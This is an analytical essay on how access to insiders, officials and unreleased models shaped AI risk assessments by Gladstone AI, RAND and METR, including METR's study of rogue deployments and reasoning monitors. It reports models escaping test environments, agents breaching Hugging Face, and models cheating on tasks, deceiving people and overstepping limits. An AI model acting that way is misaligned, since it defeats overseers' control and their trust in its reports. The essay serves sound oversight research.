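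The visit produced better evidence than the café stories because people with relevant experience looked at a real site and could question the person responsible for it, but it covered only one site. The Gladstone team later spoke to people in charge of security at other AI data centres, and told Perrigo for *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that even the most advanced centres under construction were probably vulnerable to the same attacks. This is plausible if the centres share designs and suppliers. However, the team also writes that security practices vary widely between operators, so a single visit can't support the word "every" in Perrigo's headline.

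For information about the developers, the authors relied on what they describe as a four-year collaboration with a network of insiders at top AI companies and national security agencies. They call Silicon Valley gossip "a surprisingly reliable source of information" for anyone who knows the right people. They may be right, but they do not report how many of the tips proved true, and people tend to remember the ones that did.

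One of the report's main claims, made in its opening summary, is that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier developers. Much later, the same assessment appears as the opinion of an unnamed former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. His opinion deserves weight, and Gladstone had heard about weak security from dozens of other sources. But someone who reads only the summary would not know that the claim is one official's assessment and not a finding.

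The most specific allegation came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two security flaws that he said went unfixed for months after people had reported them to security staff and management. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect current practice. This doesn't contradict the researcher, who had left the company and said he had no idea whether anyone had since fixed the flaws. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied that they had existed. Allen partly supported the report, noting that criminal gangs had already hacked into the chip company Nvidia and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than any gang. That makes theft from AI developers more believable in general, but it isn't evidence about the two flaws.

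### How much access shaped the conclusions

The two reports gave rather different advice.

| | *Defense in Depth* (2024) | *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can the US government reduce catastrophic risks from AI? | What would a government-backed superintelligence project need? |
| Interviewees | Over 200, from three governments, cloud companies, safety organisations, the security field and AI developers | Over 100, including special forces and intelligence veterans, AI developers' staff, lawyers and data centre builders |
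| Main dangers | Weaponisation and loss of control, made worse by competition | Theft and sabotage by China, loss of control, and too much power in a few hands |
| Computing power | Limit the amount used in training | Build highly secure new data centres, possibly within months |
| Other countries | Create an international agency and write safeguards into international law | Slow China's progress; cooperate only if technology can verify compliance |

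The new interviewees influenced the advice on China. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris said that people with first-hand experience of dealing with China, whether at the State Department or in the intelligence agencies, saw no deal to be made under current circumstances. According to the report, no national security professional consulted for it took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. This unanimity partly reflects the choice of interviewees, since the groups listed in the report include no specialists in Chinese politics and no Chinese researchers or officials. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, read the same report and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He thought the number of weaknesses to repair and the harm to American values were reasons to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China.

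The world also changed between the two reports. A congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched one of OpenAI's best. A new administration took office, and the unredacted report circulated in its White House. In a 2025 online comment, Edouard Harris recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the words "extinction" and even "AGI" in the first report. He did not say who had resisted. By 2025, he wrote, entire government offices took the idea of AGI seriously. His account suggests that some of the first report's restraint reflected limits on what Gladstone could get published, and that Gladstone might have written a bolder report in 2024 from the same interviews.

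The two reports also addressed different questions, which probably explains more of the difference between them than either the interviewees or the politics. Anyone studying how to protect a secret national project would interview special forces veterans and recommend better protection. The 2025 report also kept several conclusions from the first, which suggests that the new sources did not simply replace Gladstone's views with their own. Both reports warn that developers neglect security and safety under competitive pressure and that people may lose control of advanced AI, and both say the United States needs controls on its chip supply. The 2025 report even suggests that a government might choose not to build superintelligence if it could not control it.

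Gladstone did not adopt everything its sources recommended. The researcher who took Jeremie Harris aside on the tour asked Gladstone to be "more ambitious" and recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research, and he wasn't the only insider who wanted this. The first report proposed licences and a regulator instead. Gladstone's authors call nationalisation an extreme measure, "particularly at the time", so it isn't clear whether they thought it was wrong or just politically impossible. Even the 2025 report takes no position on whether to start a national project, and it says that most of the specialists consulted doubted the government could run one well from day to day.

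Access had a more visible effect on another recommendation. Gladstone reports that dozens of insiders, in both AI companies and government, complained that developers used their policy teams to filter what officials heard. It concluded that officials needed direct, trusted channels to technical researchers, with protection for whistleblowers. Gladstone was advising the government to gather information much as it had done. The advice is reasonable, because managers have an interest in what officials hear. But researchers with direct channels to the government would have their own biases, and the worried ones would probably use those channels most.

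The report's main text says that most executives underestimate how effective foreign spies can be. In a footnote, a former OpenAI researcher objects that OpenAI's leaders understood perfectly well and didn't care, because they would lose more by falling behind than by having bad security. He added that this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. Gladstone deserves credit for printing both the objection and the caveat. The disagreement matters for policy because the intelligence briefings that the report recommends should help if executives are ignorant, but if they are indifferent, only penalties or binding rules are likely to work.

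His dissent, however, was harsher on OpenAI than the text it challenged. The report gives milder dissent less room. It quotes another former OpenAI researcher, who said the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company". Some current employees disagreed, which the report mentions in part of a sentence without quoting them. Former employees can speak more freely but may have left because they were unhappy, while current employees have jobs and shares to protect. Readers would need both sides at similar length to judge between them.

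Gladstone made one attempt to measure bias among its sources. Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to obtain regulation that keeps out competitors. If so, researchers with a financial stake in a developer might express more concern than those without one. Gladstone compared the views of 12 current and former researchers and saw "no noticeable difference", but with so few people it could have missed a large one. Suppose that six had a stake and six didn't, and that five of those with a stake were very worried but only one of the others was. Even if having a stake made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in one direction or the other, about 8% of the time (74 of the 924 ways to pick which six of the twelve are very worried).

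### What anonymous sources can prove

Insiders agreed to talk because they would remain anonymous, but their anonymity also made it hard for companies to defend themselves. The Gladstone AI team told The Washington Times that it would not link particular problems to particular companies, to protect its sources. Google DeepMind could therefore reply only in general terms, saying that it took safety seriously and would follow its principles. Developers with excellent security had no way to clear themselves, because readers could not tell which companies had the problems. This also shielded developers with terrible security from specific criticism.

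Several anonymous sources are better than one only if they are independent. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has ignored a serious flaw, which is odds of 0.25. An insider then reports the flaw, and the reader thinks such a report is three times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. This triples the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. A second, independent report triples them again to 2.25, or 69%. But if the second insider only heard the story from the first, the probability stays at 43%, however many more colleagues repeat it. In a small community where people gossip freely, an author who has heard something from five people may have only one real source.

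The 2025 report contains an example of better practice. When a researcher harshly criticised the character of one developer's chief executive, Gladstone interviewed several other people who had dealt with the executive professionally. According to the report, their views varied but a majority broadly agreed with the researcher. The report doesn't say how many people Gladstone asked, how it chose them or whether any of them had discussed the executive with each other.

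Anonymous stories can also affect people who have no chance to respond. A former senior national security executive told Gladstone AI about a power cut at a student residence in Berkeley. He said Chinese students there panicked because they had to check in regularly with the authorities in China and feared for their relatives if they missed a check-in. A member of the residence's staff had told this to counterintelligence officers. Gladstone uses the story to help argue for strict vetting of researchers with ties to China, a large group that it says has been invaluable to American AI. Readers can't establish how many students were involved or what obligations they had, and the researchers who would face the vetting can't challenge the story.

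Redactions make checking harder still. The public version of the 2025 report replaces many passages with asterisks and randomises their length, so readers can't tell how much is missing. Some of the gaps are in the recommendations, so the public can't judge parts of what Gladstone wants the government to do. It is reasonable to withhold details that would help an attacker, but Gladstone could still have stated, for each important claim, roughly how many people supported it, whether they had witnessed it and whether the company had a chance to respond. An independent reviewer who promised confidentiality could also have compared the claims with the interview notes, and neither step would have exposed anyone.

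### Which claims have held up

By late 2026, it is possible to check some of what the insiders and the authors said.

| Claim | Where it came from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hackers and thieves target AI developers | Insiders at several developers | Confirmed by public cases |
| Hostile states regularly steal model weights | Insiders | Uncheckable |
| One developer games its safety tests | An expert with "direct knowledge" | Uncheckable, because the developer is unnamed |
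| Two serious flaws at OpenAI went unfixed for months | A former researcher | Uncheckable; OpenAI called the claims outdated |
| Advanced models get around restrictions in ways their developers did not expect | Researchers and published tests | Confirmed |
| AI will write 75% of the code at the insiders' developer by the end of 2025 | Insiders, early 2025 | Right about the direction; the figure is uncheckable |
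| China will quietly delay shipments of data centre parts | The authors | Uncheckable |

Harris and Harris argue that later events justified the security warnings, citing a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and a hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. These cases confirm that the threat is real. The insiders' gravest claim was that states were regularly stealing model weights, but none of the public cases they list involves weights. A successful theft might never become public, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence against the claim.

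The report's warning about control has held up. It cited a published test in which an OpenAI model, faced with a broken exercise, found an unplanned way out of its test environment to complete the task. It also said that researchers had privately told Gladstone of more such cases. Readers could not examine those private accounts, but later events supported them when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in 2026, outside any test.

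The forecast about code is hard to score because the insiders did not name their company or define the measure. In February 2025, they said AI had written as much as 50% of their company's codebase, and they expected 75% by the end of the year. If they meant the whole codebase, a company with 10 million lines, half of them written by AI, would have to add another 10 million, all written by AI, to reach 75%, unless it also replaced or deleted old code. If they meant newly written code, AI's share only had to rise from half to three-quarters, a much smaller change. AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, so the insiders were right that its share would keep growing, but outsiders cannot tell whether it reached 75% at their company on time.

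The researchers' estimates of a 4% to 20% chance of AI catastrophe in 2024 have also proved almost impossible to test. No catastrophe happened that year, but the probability of that outcome was 96% under the lowest estimate and 80% under the highest, so it favours the lowest by a factor of only 0.96 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2. The question also asked about ending up on a *path* to catastrophe, so someone could still argue that the world took that path in 2024 and hasn't yet reached the end.

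The prediction about data centre parts has a similar problem. Gladstone AI expected China to divert components to its own projects without announcing it, so Americans would see only longer delays and blame them on high demand. But high demand would also cause longer delays, so nobody could tell the two explanations apart without evidence from the manufacturers.

None of the claims in the table has turned out to be clearly false, but many of them can't be tested. The first report's example of a limit just above GPT-4 has held up less well. Developers have since trained many far more capable models, which a ban at that level would have stopped, and so far none has caused a disaster on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction. Gladstone could reply that it never proposed that exact limit, that the agency could have raised it as evidence of safety accumulated, and that surviving a risk doesn't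 show it was small. Edouard Harris made the last point to Perrigo in 2024, when he compared the development of AI to Russian roulette, in which each harmless pull of the trigger encourages the next.

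## Access to government officials: contracts, briefings and expert workshops

Gladstone AI's founders were talking to government officials well before they had a government contract. Jeremie and Edouard Harris were running an AI start-up in 2020 when OpenAI released GPT-3, which convinced them that AI was about to improve very quickly. They decided to leave the start-up. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that they spent the next year researching AI safety and briefing senior defence and security figures in the United States, Canada and Britain.

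### From briefings to a contract

The US briefings began in 2021, according to TIME. Officials at many of the early ones agreed that the risks were serious but told the brothers that another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and with risks from new technology. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered the 247-page report in February 2024.

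The bureau therefore wanted an assessment of AI partly because Gladstone's founders had told it that AI was dangerous, so the State Department's interest is not independent support for Gladstone's concerns. There is nothing improper about this, since officials have to hear about a new risk from someone, and a small technical team may well notice it first.

The report helped Gladstone AI reach more officials. In June 2024 the firm launched a briefing series with a policy guide for Congress. It advertised the series as "objective", although the guide urged Congress to strengthen licensing and liability rules. The announcement quoted Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who said the team had prepared the department's leaders for generative AI well before ChatGPT. In 2025 the brothers told Perrigo that their unredacted second report had circulated in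 the White House. The White House did not respond to his request for comment, so the claim rests on the brothers' word. Even if it is true, officials may have circulated the report without agreeing with it.

Gladstone avoids money from investors and donors and earns most of its revenue from government. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that officials needed advice independent of big technology companies and of groups with ideological biases. This frees Gladstone from developers' money but makes it depend on agencies. In June 2025 it won an Air Force contract to modernise flight testing with AI. Federal Compass' *Flight Test Modernization Using Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a contracts database, shows that the Air Force received one offer, set a ceiling of $5 million and has committed $720,000 so far, nearly three times the value of the State Department contract. The Air Force is paying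 Gladstone to put AI to use, whereas a security agency might reward a consultancy for finding threats, so it isn't obvious which way this customer would push the firm's risk assessments.

### What officials can add

Officials sometimes know about attacks that never became public. Perrigo wrote that while researching the 2025 report, the Harris brothers were told by national security officials and data centre operators that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading US company's AI data centre. They also heard about a failed attack on a similar centre that would have shut it down for months. A real theft is better evidence of danger than a list of weaknesses an attacker might exploit, but the brothers named neither the companies nor the attackers, so readers can't check either story.

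Expertise can also come with assumptions. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defence against sabotaged hardware was to control every component from the mine to installation. He based this on the standards for other weapons of mass destruction. He probably knows a great deal about how spies tamper with equipment, but that experience doesn't settle whether AI should meet the standards of a nuclear programme. The brothers concede that perfect security is impossible and that a country in a race must balance security against speed.

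In an interview with GZERO, Jeremie Harris called Gladstone's workshops with government weapons specialists "unprecedented." The workshops were well suited to assessing whether AI could help someone build a weapon, but the specialists had less to offer on whether a future AI system would escape human control or how quickly algorithms will improve.

Harris and colleagues call the assumptions behind their computing limits "expert-vetted", but also warn that some recommendations may be flawed and need checking by specialists. Gladstone could have shown what the workshops achieved by listing the main objections and its response to each, without naming attendees.

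The contract probably did not determine the report's main themes. The report divides catastrophic risk into weaponisation and loss of control, and the brothers were already teaching senior US defence and security officials about both risks roughly a year before the contract and the release of ChatGPT. Officials may still have influenced the report's comparison of AI to weapons of mass destruction, but by 2022 they and the brothers had been talking for more than a year, so it would be hard to work out who had persuaded whom.

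Some meetings with officials taught Gladstone more about politics than about risk. Harris and Harris write that they spoke to dozens of congressional offices to find out which ideas politicians would currently accept. Knowing this helps an adviser write recommendations that somebody might adopt. It also gives the adviser a reason to weaken a recommendation, and readers may then mistake a political compromise for a technical judgment.

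### What a commission adds

The first page of the 2024 report carries a disclaimer that the authors' views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. News coverage gave more prominence to the government's role. TIME called it a "Government-Commissioned Report" in its headline, although it quoted the disclaimer further down the article. WORLD, a Christian news magazine, used the headline "Report commissioned by Biden administration gives dire warning about AI", which made one bureau's contract sound like a project of the whole administration. The Washington Times attributed the findings to "U.S. government-backed researchers". Gladstone's Edouard Harris used similar language on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025, calling the study a "state department backed report".

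The State Department was less enthusiastic, telling The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was "just one of many sources" that it and other agencies might consult, and that people in AI disagreed about the nature and urgency of the risks. It did not respond when TIME asked whether the bureau had decided to add AI to its list. The public therefore doesn't know whether the report influenced the decision it was supposed to inform.

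The bureau later funded work in the area. The U.S. Department of State's *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development* offered $2 million in grants, with applications due three months after Gladstone delivered its report. Gladstone's insiders had complained about the same kind of security. The bureau may have acted on their complaints, or it may already have had the same worry when it commissioned the report.

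A commission shows that one office thought a question was worth $250,000, and it probably makes it easier to bring together experts from several agencies. It doesn't make their answers more reliable or the sample representative. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, pointed to a critical social media post as a summary of his view of the report. One person replying to that post thought a Twitter poll would have given more representative data. That criticism is fair for the parts of the report that describe what developers' staff believe, but not for those that rely on technical argument.

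### Carrying messages from insiders to officials

Gladstone also acted as a go-between for policymakers and safety researchers at AI developers. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT, the team could tell "basically any policymaker" what these researchers were reporting, and the policymaker would take it seriously if the explanation was clear. Officials had few other ways to hear from the researchers. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that the government did not really know what was happening inside AI companies, and that the companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to officials. This is one person's account, but even if it is exaggerated, employees who believe it might avoid officials.

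Jeremie Harris said on The Cognitive Revolution that people at OpenAI were very nervous and begged Gladstone not to reveal that they had spoken to it, while people at Anthropic seemed comfortable disagreeing with their leaders. He attributed this difference to culture, and he may be right, but the difference also makes the two sets of interviews hard to compare. An OpenAI employee with a minor complaint had little reason to take the risk, so those who came forward may have had unusually serious complaints, which would make the company look worse than it was. If fear silenced the employees who knew most, the company would have looked better than it was.

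A go-between adds a second selection effect. In the earlier example, 20% of a developer's staff were worried about safety, but 60% of those who agreed to an interview were, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose the go-between has limited time with officials and is twice as likely to pass on a worried employee's account as anyone else's. The odds then double to 3 to 1, so 75% of the accounts officials hear come from worried employees.

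Briefings can also omit details about who holds a view. Jeremie Harris told Canadian members of parliament that the temptation to take risks with AI would be strongest when the danger was greatest. "That's what we keep hearing from these labs," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The 2024 report attributes a very similar view to one safety researcher. Harris may have heard it from many people, but the members couldn't tell whether it was common, and they couldn't question anyone who held it.

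Officials' main alternative was to listen to the developers' policy teams, which many insiders accused of filtering what the government heard. Hearing from both the policy teams and Gladstone is better than hearing from either alone, but combining an optimistic account with a pessimistic one doesn't produce an accurate one. Officials also need to know how each side chose what to pass on.

In 2021 hardly anyone was giving officials a different view. Jeremie Harris recalled on the podcast that he had urged others who worried about AI to speak up while few other people were addressing the subject. Officials may have agreed with the early briefings because the argument was strong, or because they had not heard the reply to it. Harris told VentureBeat that after ChatGPT, opinion polarised and big technology companies spent heavily on lobbying. That made his work harder but exposed officials to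 more disagreement.

Writers have since reached officials without a contract or an appointment. Edouard Harris said in 2025 that almost everyone in government whose work touched on advanced AI knew of *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Critics of either work can read what the officials read, which is rarely possible with a private briefing.

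### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The RAND Corporation, a large nonprofit think tank, seems to have come much closer than Gladstone to writing policy. The fourth section of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies developing the most powerful models to give the government information about their training and safety tests.

In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, asked RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to explain RAND's part in the executive order. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the fourth section. He added that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. But the official testified only about six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting was probably well advanced.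 The White House may have taken RAND's advice, or the official may have recommended measures already in the draft.

Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND was too close to them. When Biden signed the order, Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, who held an adjunct post at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board. RAND also received $16 million in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a $10.5 million gift that October for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

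Parts of the letter are weak. Cruz called the foundation the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, but most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was, however, a major early investor in Anthropic. Cruz also accused RAND of helping the government censor social media, which has no bearing on who drafted the order.

RAND played down its role. According to Cruz, Matheny said days before the signing that RAND was helping with the draft, and a spokesperson later described its work as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible, since RAND's staff could have written drafts without Matheny, their chief executive. Only the drafts would show how much of RAND's wording survived.

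Matheny had worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), he hired Benjamin Buchanan there from a Georgetown University research centre that Matheny had founded and that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a shared opinion doesn't show that the donor dictated it.

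Gladstone published its report under its authors' names, and critics attacked its proposals within a day. RAND's drafts were private, so critics could not dispute the wording before it became policy, and they learned of RAND's involvement from journalists. Private drafting may have produced a better order, because officials can speak frankly and correct practical mistakes. But it also made it much harder for outsiders to find out whose judgment they were relying on.

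### Government testing in 2026

By 2026 the heads of technology companies were lobbying the president directly. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had played a key role in lobbying Trump against signing an order on AI. Trump nevertheless issued an AI order in June, which provided for voluntary government review of powerful models before their release.

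The government also had stronger powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Kirsten Gillibrand and four other senators wrote in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that officials had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning a limited way around the models' safeguards. The department and Anthropic negotiated in private for eighteen days before the department fully lifted the restrictions. While the concern was secret, outside assessors couldn't judge whether it justified shutting down two models.

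In August the White House and the leading developers agreed on a framework for the voluntary reviews. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that a developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before its release, and that officials from several parts of the administration will examine it under tight security. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using tests that may be classified. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. It reportedly covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

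People who disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, said the rulebook could not work if only technology companies knew what was in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers objected because customers might prefer models that appeared to have government approval.

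The reviews could still give officials much better evidence than they had in 2022. Thirty days with a model is several times longer than Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Officials can also run their own tests instead of relying on what a consultancy's contacts believe.

But the framework leaves large gaps. The government reportedly wants models that are almost ready for launch, so officials may not see earlier versions that a company is already using internally. Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Testing a model also cannot show whether its developer ignored a security warning.

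Insiders have less need of a private messenger for general concerns, which they can raise publicly. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to regulate AI. *‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, describes how Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning and how Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who still worked there, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at under 10%. Officials can learn from an open letter that many employees are afraid, but an employee who knows of a particular unfixed flaw can't safely disclose it there and still needs a confidential way to report it.

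Private intermediaries therefore matter less now for alerting officials to the dangers of AI or explaining what a finished model can do. They are still useful for covering what the reviews leave out, such as internal use, security practices and the experience of staff. They could also help the public judge the government's conclusions, if the government lets them see the evidence. The senators asked the administration whether independent experts could take part in its benchmarking, and under what legal authority. If the answer is no, outside assessors will have to ask both the developers and the government for evidence, and the government, which can classify it, may be harder to persuade.

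## Reviews based on unpublished models and documents

Officials keep much of their model testing secret, but nonprofit evaluators have had early access to some models since 2023 and have published much of what they learned. Outsiders can therefore judge, at least in part, what this early access added.

### The 2023 pilots

METR's team was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023. Some people concluded that the team had audited the models. METR later wrote that it had not, and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Under nondisclosure agreements, the team had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to influence the decision to release.

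The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI gave the testers several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and they could not fine-tune any of them. The final model could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that these improvements were relevant to some of the earlier versions' weaknesses. It added that the testers would need to examine the final model and do their own fine-tuning to judge its dangerous abilities reliably. Any reassurance from the outside test was therefore based on weaker versions than the one OpenAI released.

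### Testing windows

Early access has since become more common, but it is usually short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the access periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Claude researched the list, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it.

| Model | Tester | Reported period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
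| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

The table leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed, so the tests it includes may not be typical. Even disclosed lengths can conflict, as when OpenAI said the testing of its o3 and o4-mini models lasted 15 days and METR said three weeks. Of the tests in the table, only METR's work on GPT-5 came close to the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate. METR received that model four weeks before its release and spent three weeks testing it.

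A week is long enough to run existing tests on a new model, but it leaves little time to design new ones if the model does something those tests don't cover. Apollo Research had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. This was more honest than a hurried report that found no problems, but it gave the public neither a warning nor reassurance.

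Testers also need time to read the results. If a model attempts each of 100 tasks six times, it produces 600 transcripts. At 20 minutes each, one person would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them. A small team with a week has to skim, read a sample or let another AI model do the reading. Models sometimes cheat, which can make a high score meaningless, and someone skimming may miss it. While measuring how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated. It had found five for Claude Opus 4.5, but it checked the two models differently.

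Short testing periods usually rule out studies with human participants as well. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people, give some of them the model and wait for the results. A developer could allow more time by sharing an earlier version, but that version may differ from the one it releases, as it did with GPT-4.

### The Frontier Risk Report

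METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assesses companies instead of single models, which avoids the rush before a release. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. This approach suits risks that do not depend on a release date, since a developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it.

METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. The companies provided METR with their best internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. They also told METR what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public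 report within those limits. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the public report is more than 300 pages long.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments hard to shut down. It expected the danger to grow substantially within months as models improved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the evidence for each part of this conclusion.

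| Question | METR's finding | Evidence from tests and public sources | Unpublished evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check; they were weaker at strategic judgment | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, public accounts of real use | How staff used agents |
| Would they attempt harmful actions? | They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios | Public incident reports, cheating in METR's own tests | Incidents that companies reported privately |
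| Could safeguards stop them? | Monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work, though monitoring systems varied in quality | Tests with the models' reasoning switched off | Details of the models' architecture, statements about training, descriptions of monitoring |

METR ran its own tests on the companies' internal models as well as on public ones, so even the third column depends partly on access. An outsider could still have come close to the first two findings, because developers had already published many cases of agents cheating or exceeding their instructions, and anyone can give a public model a long programming task. By testing the internal models, METR learned whether the same was true of systems the public could not use.

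The finding about attempts to gain power depends more on the companies' openness. METR wrote that it was not aware of any egregious cases outside artificial scenarios. This is stronger evidence than the same statement from someone relying on public reports, because four developers had told METR about unpublished incidents. But the companies may not have noticed every incident, and METR could not count incidents that nobody reported.

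Access mattered most for the finding about safeguards. METR concluded that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor that reads the text has a good chance of noticing a complicated plan. This follows from how the models are built, and black-box testing could not have established it as firmly. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. A model trained that way might produce readable text that had little to do with how it reached its answer. A company would take a considerable risk by lying about this, since many of its engineers would know, but it could be mistaken about the side effects of its training.

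According to the *Progress Report*, the depth of access and breadth of analysis let METR state an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. METR was writing for its donors, who would like to hear that the access was worth having, but the claim that access increased its confidence fits the evidence on safeguards. It is harder to tell whether access also changed METR's verdict. To find out, readers would need a verdict that METR had recorded before it saw the private material, which would take little extra work in the next round.

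### What METR left out of the public report

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It stated that, apart from the cases it noted, nothing the companies had redacted was important to those conclusions. The report does not note the removal of some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR sent the companies a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

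A company could also have left the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. If one had left because its private report was alarming, the public would have read only about the others and might have formed too favourable a view of the industry. The four named companies stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

METR wrote with unusual frankness that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A careful author would drop a weak and irrelevant claim about anyone, so readers may have lost little from these omissions. They still fit the theory that dependence on access affects minor and ambiguous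 findings first, and METR's admission is better evidence for that theory than an outsider's suspicion would be.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which was probably a bigger loss for readers. It found that monitoring systems varied in quality, and a customer or regulator would want to know whose were weak. Gladstone AI's readers had the same problem, but each company in METR's review at least received a private report it could act on. Anyone allowed to read those private reports could also count the adverse findings left out of the public one.

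### The March review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR has also reviewed risk assessments that Anthropic wrote about its own models. In such reviews, the assessor checks the developer's argument against unpublished evidence. For a forerunner of these reviews in October 2025, METR (2025) says it received an unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from tests of Claude's behaviour and internal evidence about the model's abilities.

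METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It described eight ways this could happen, such as the model undermining safety research or tampering with future models' training data, and argued that the overall risk was very low but not negligible.

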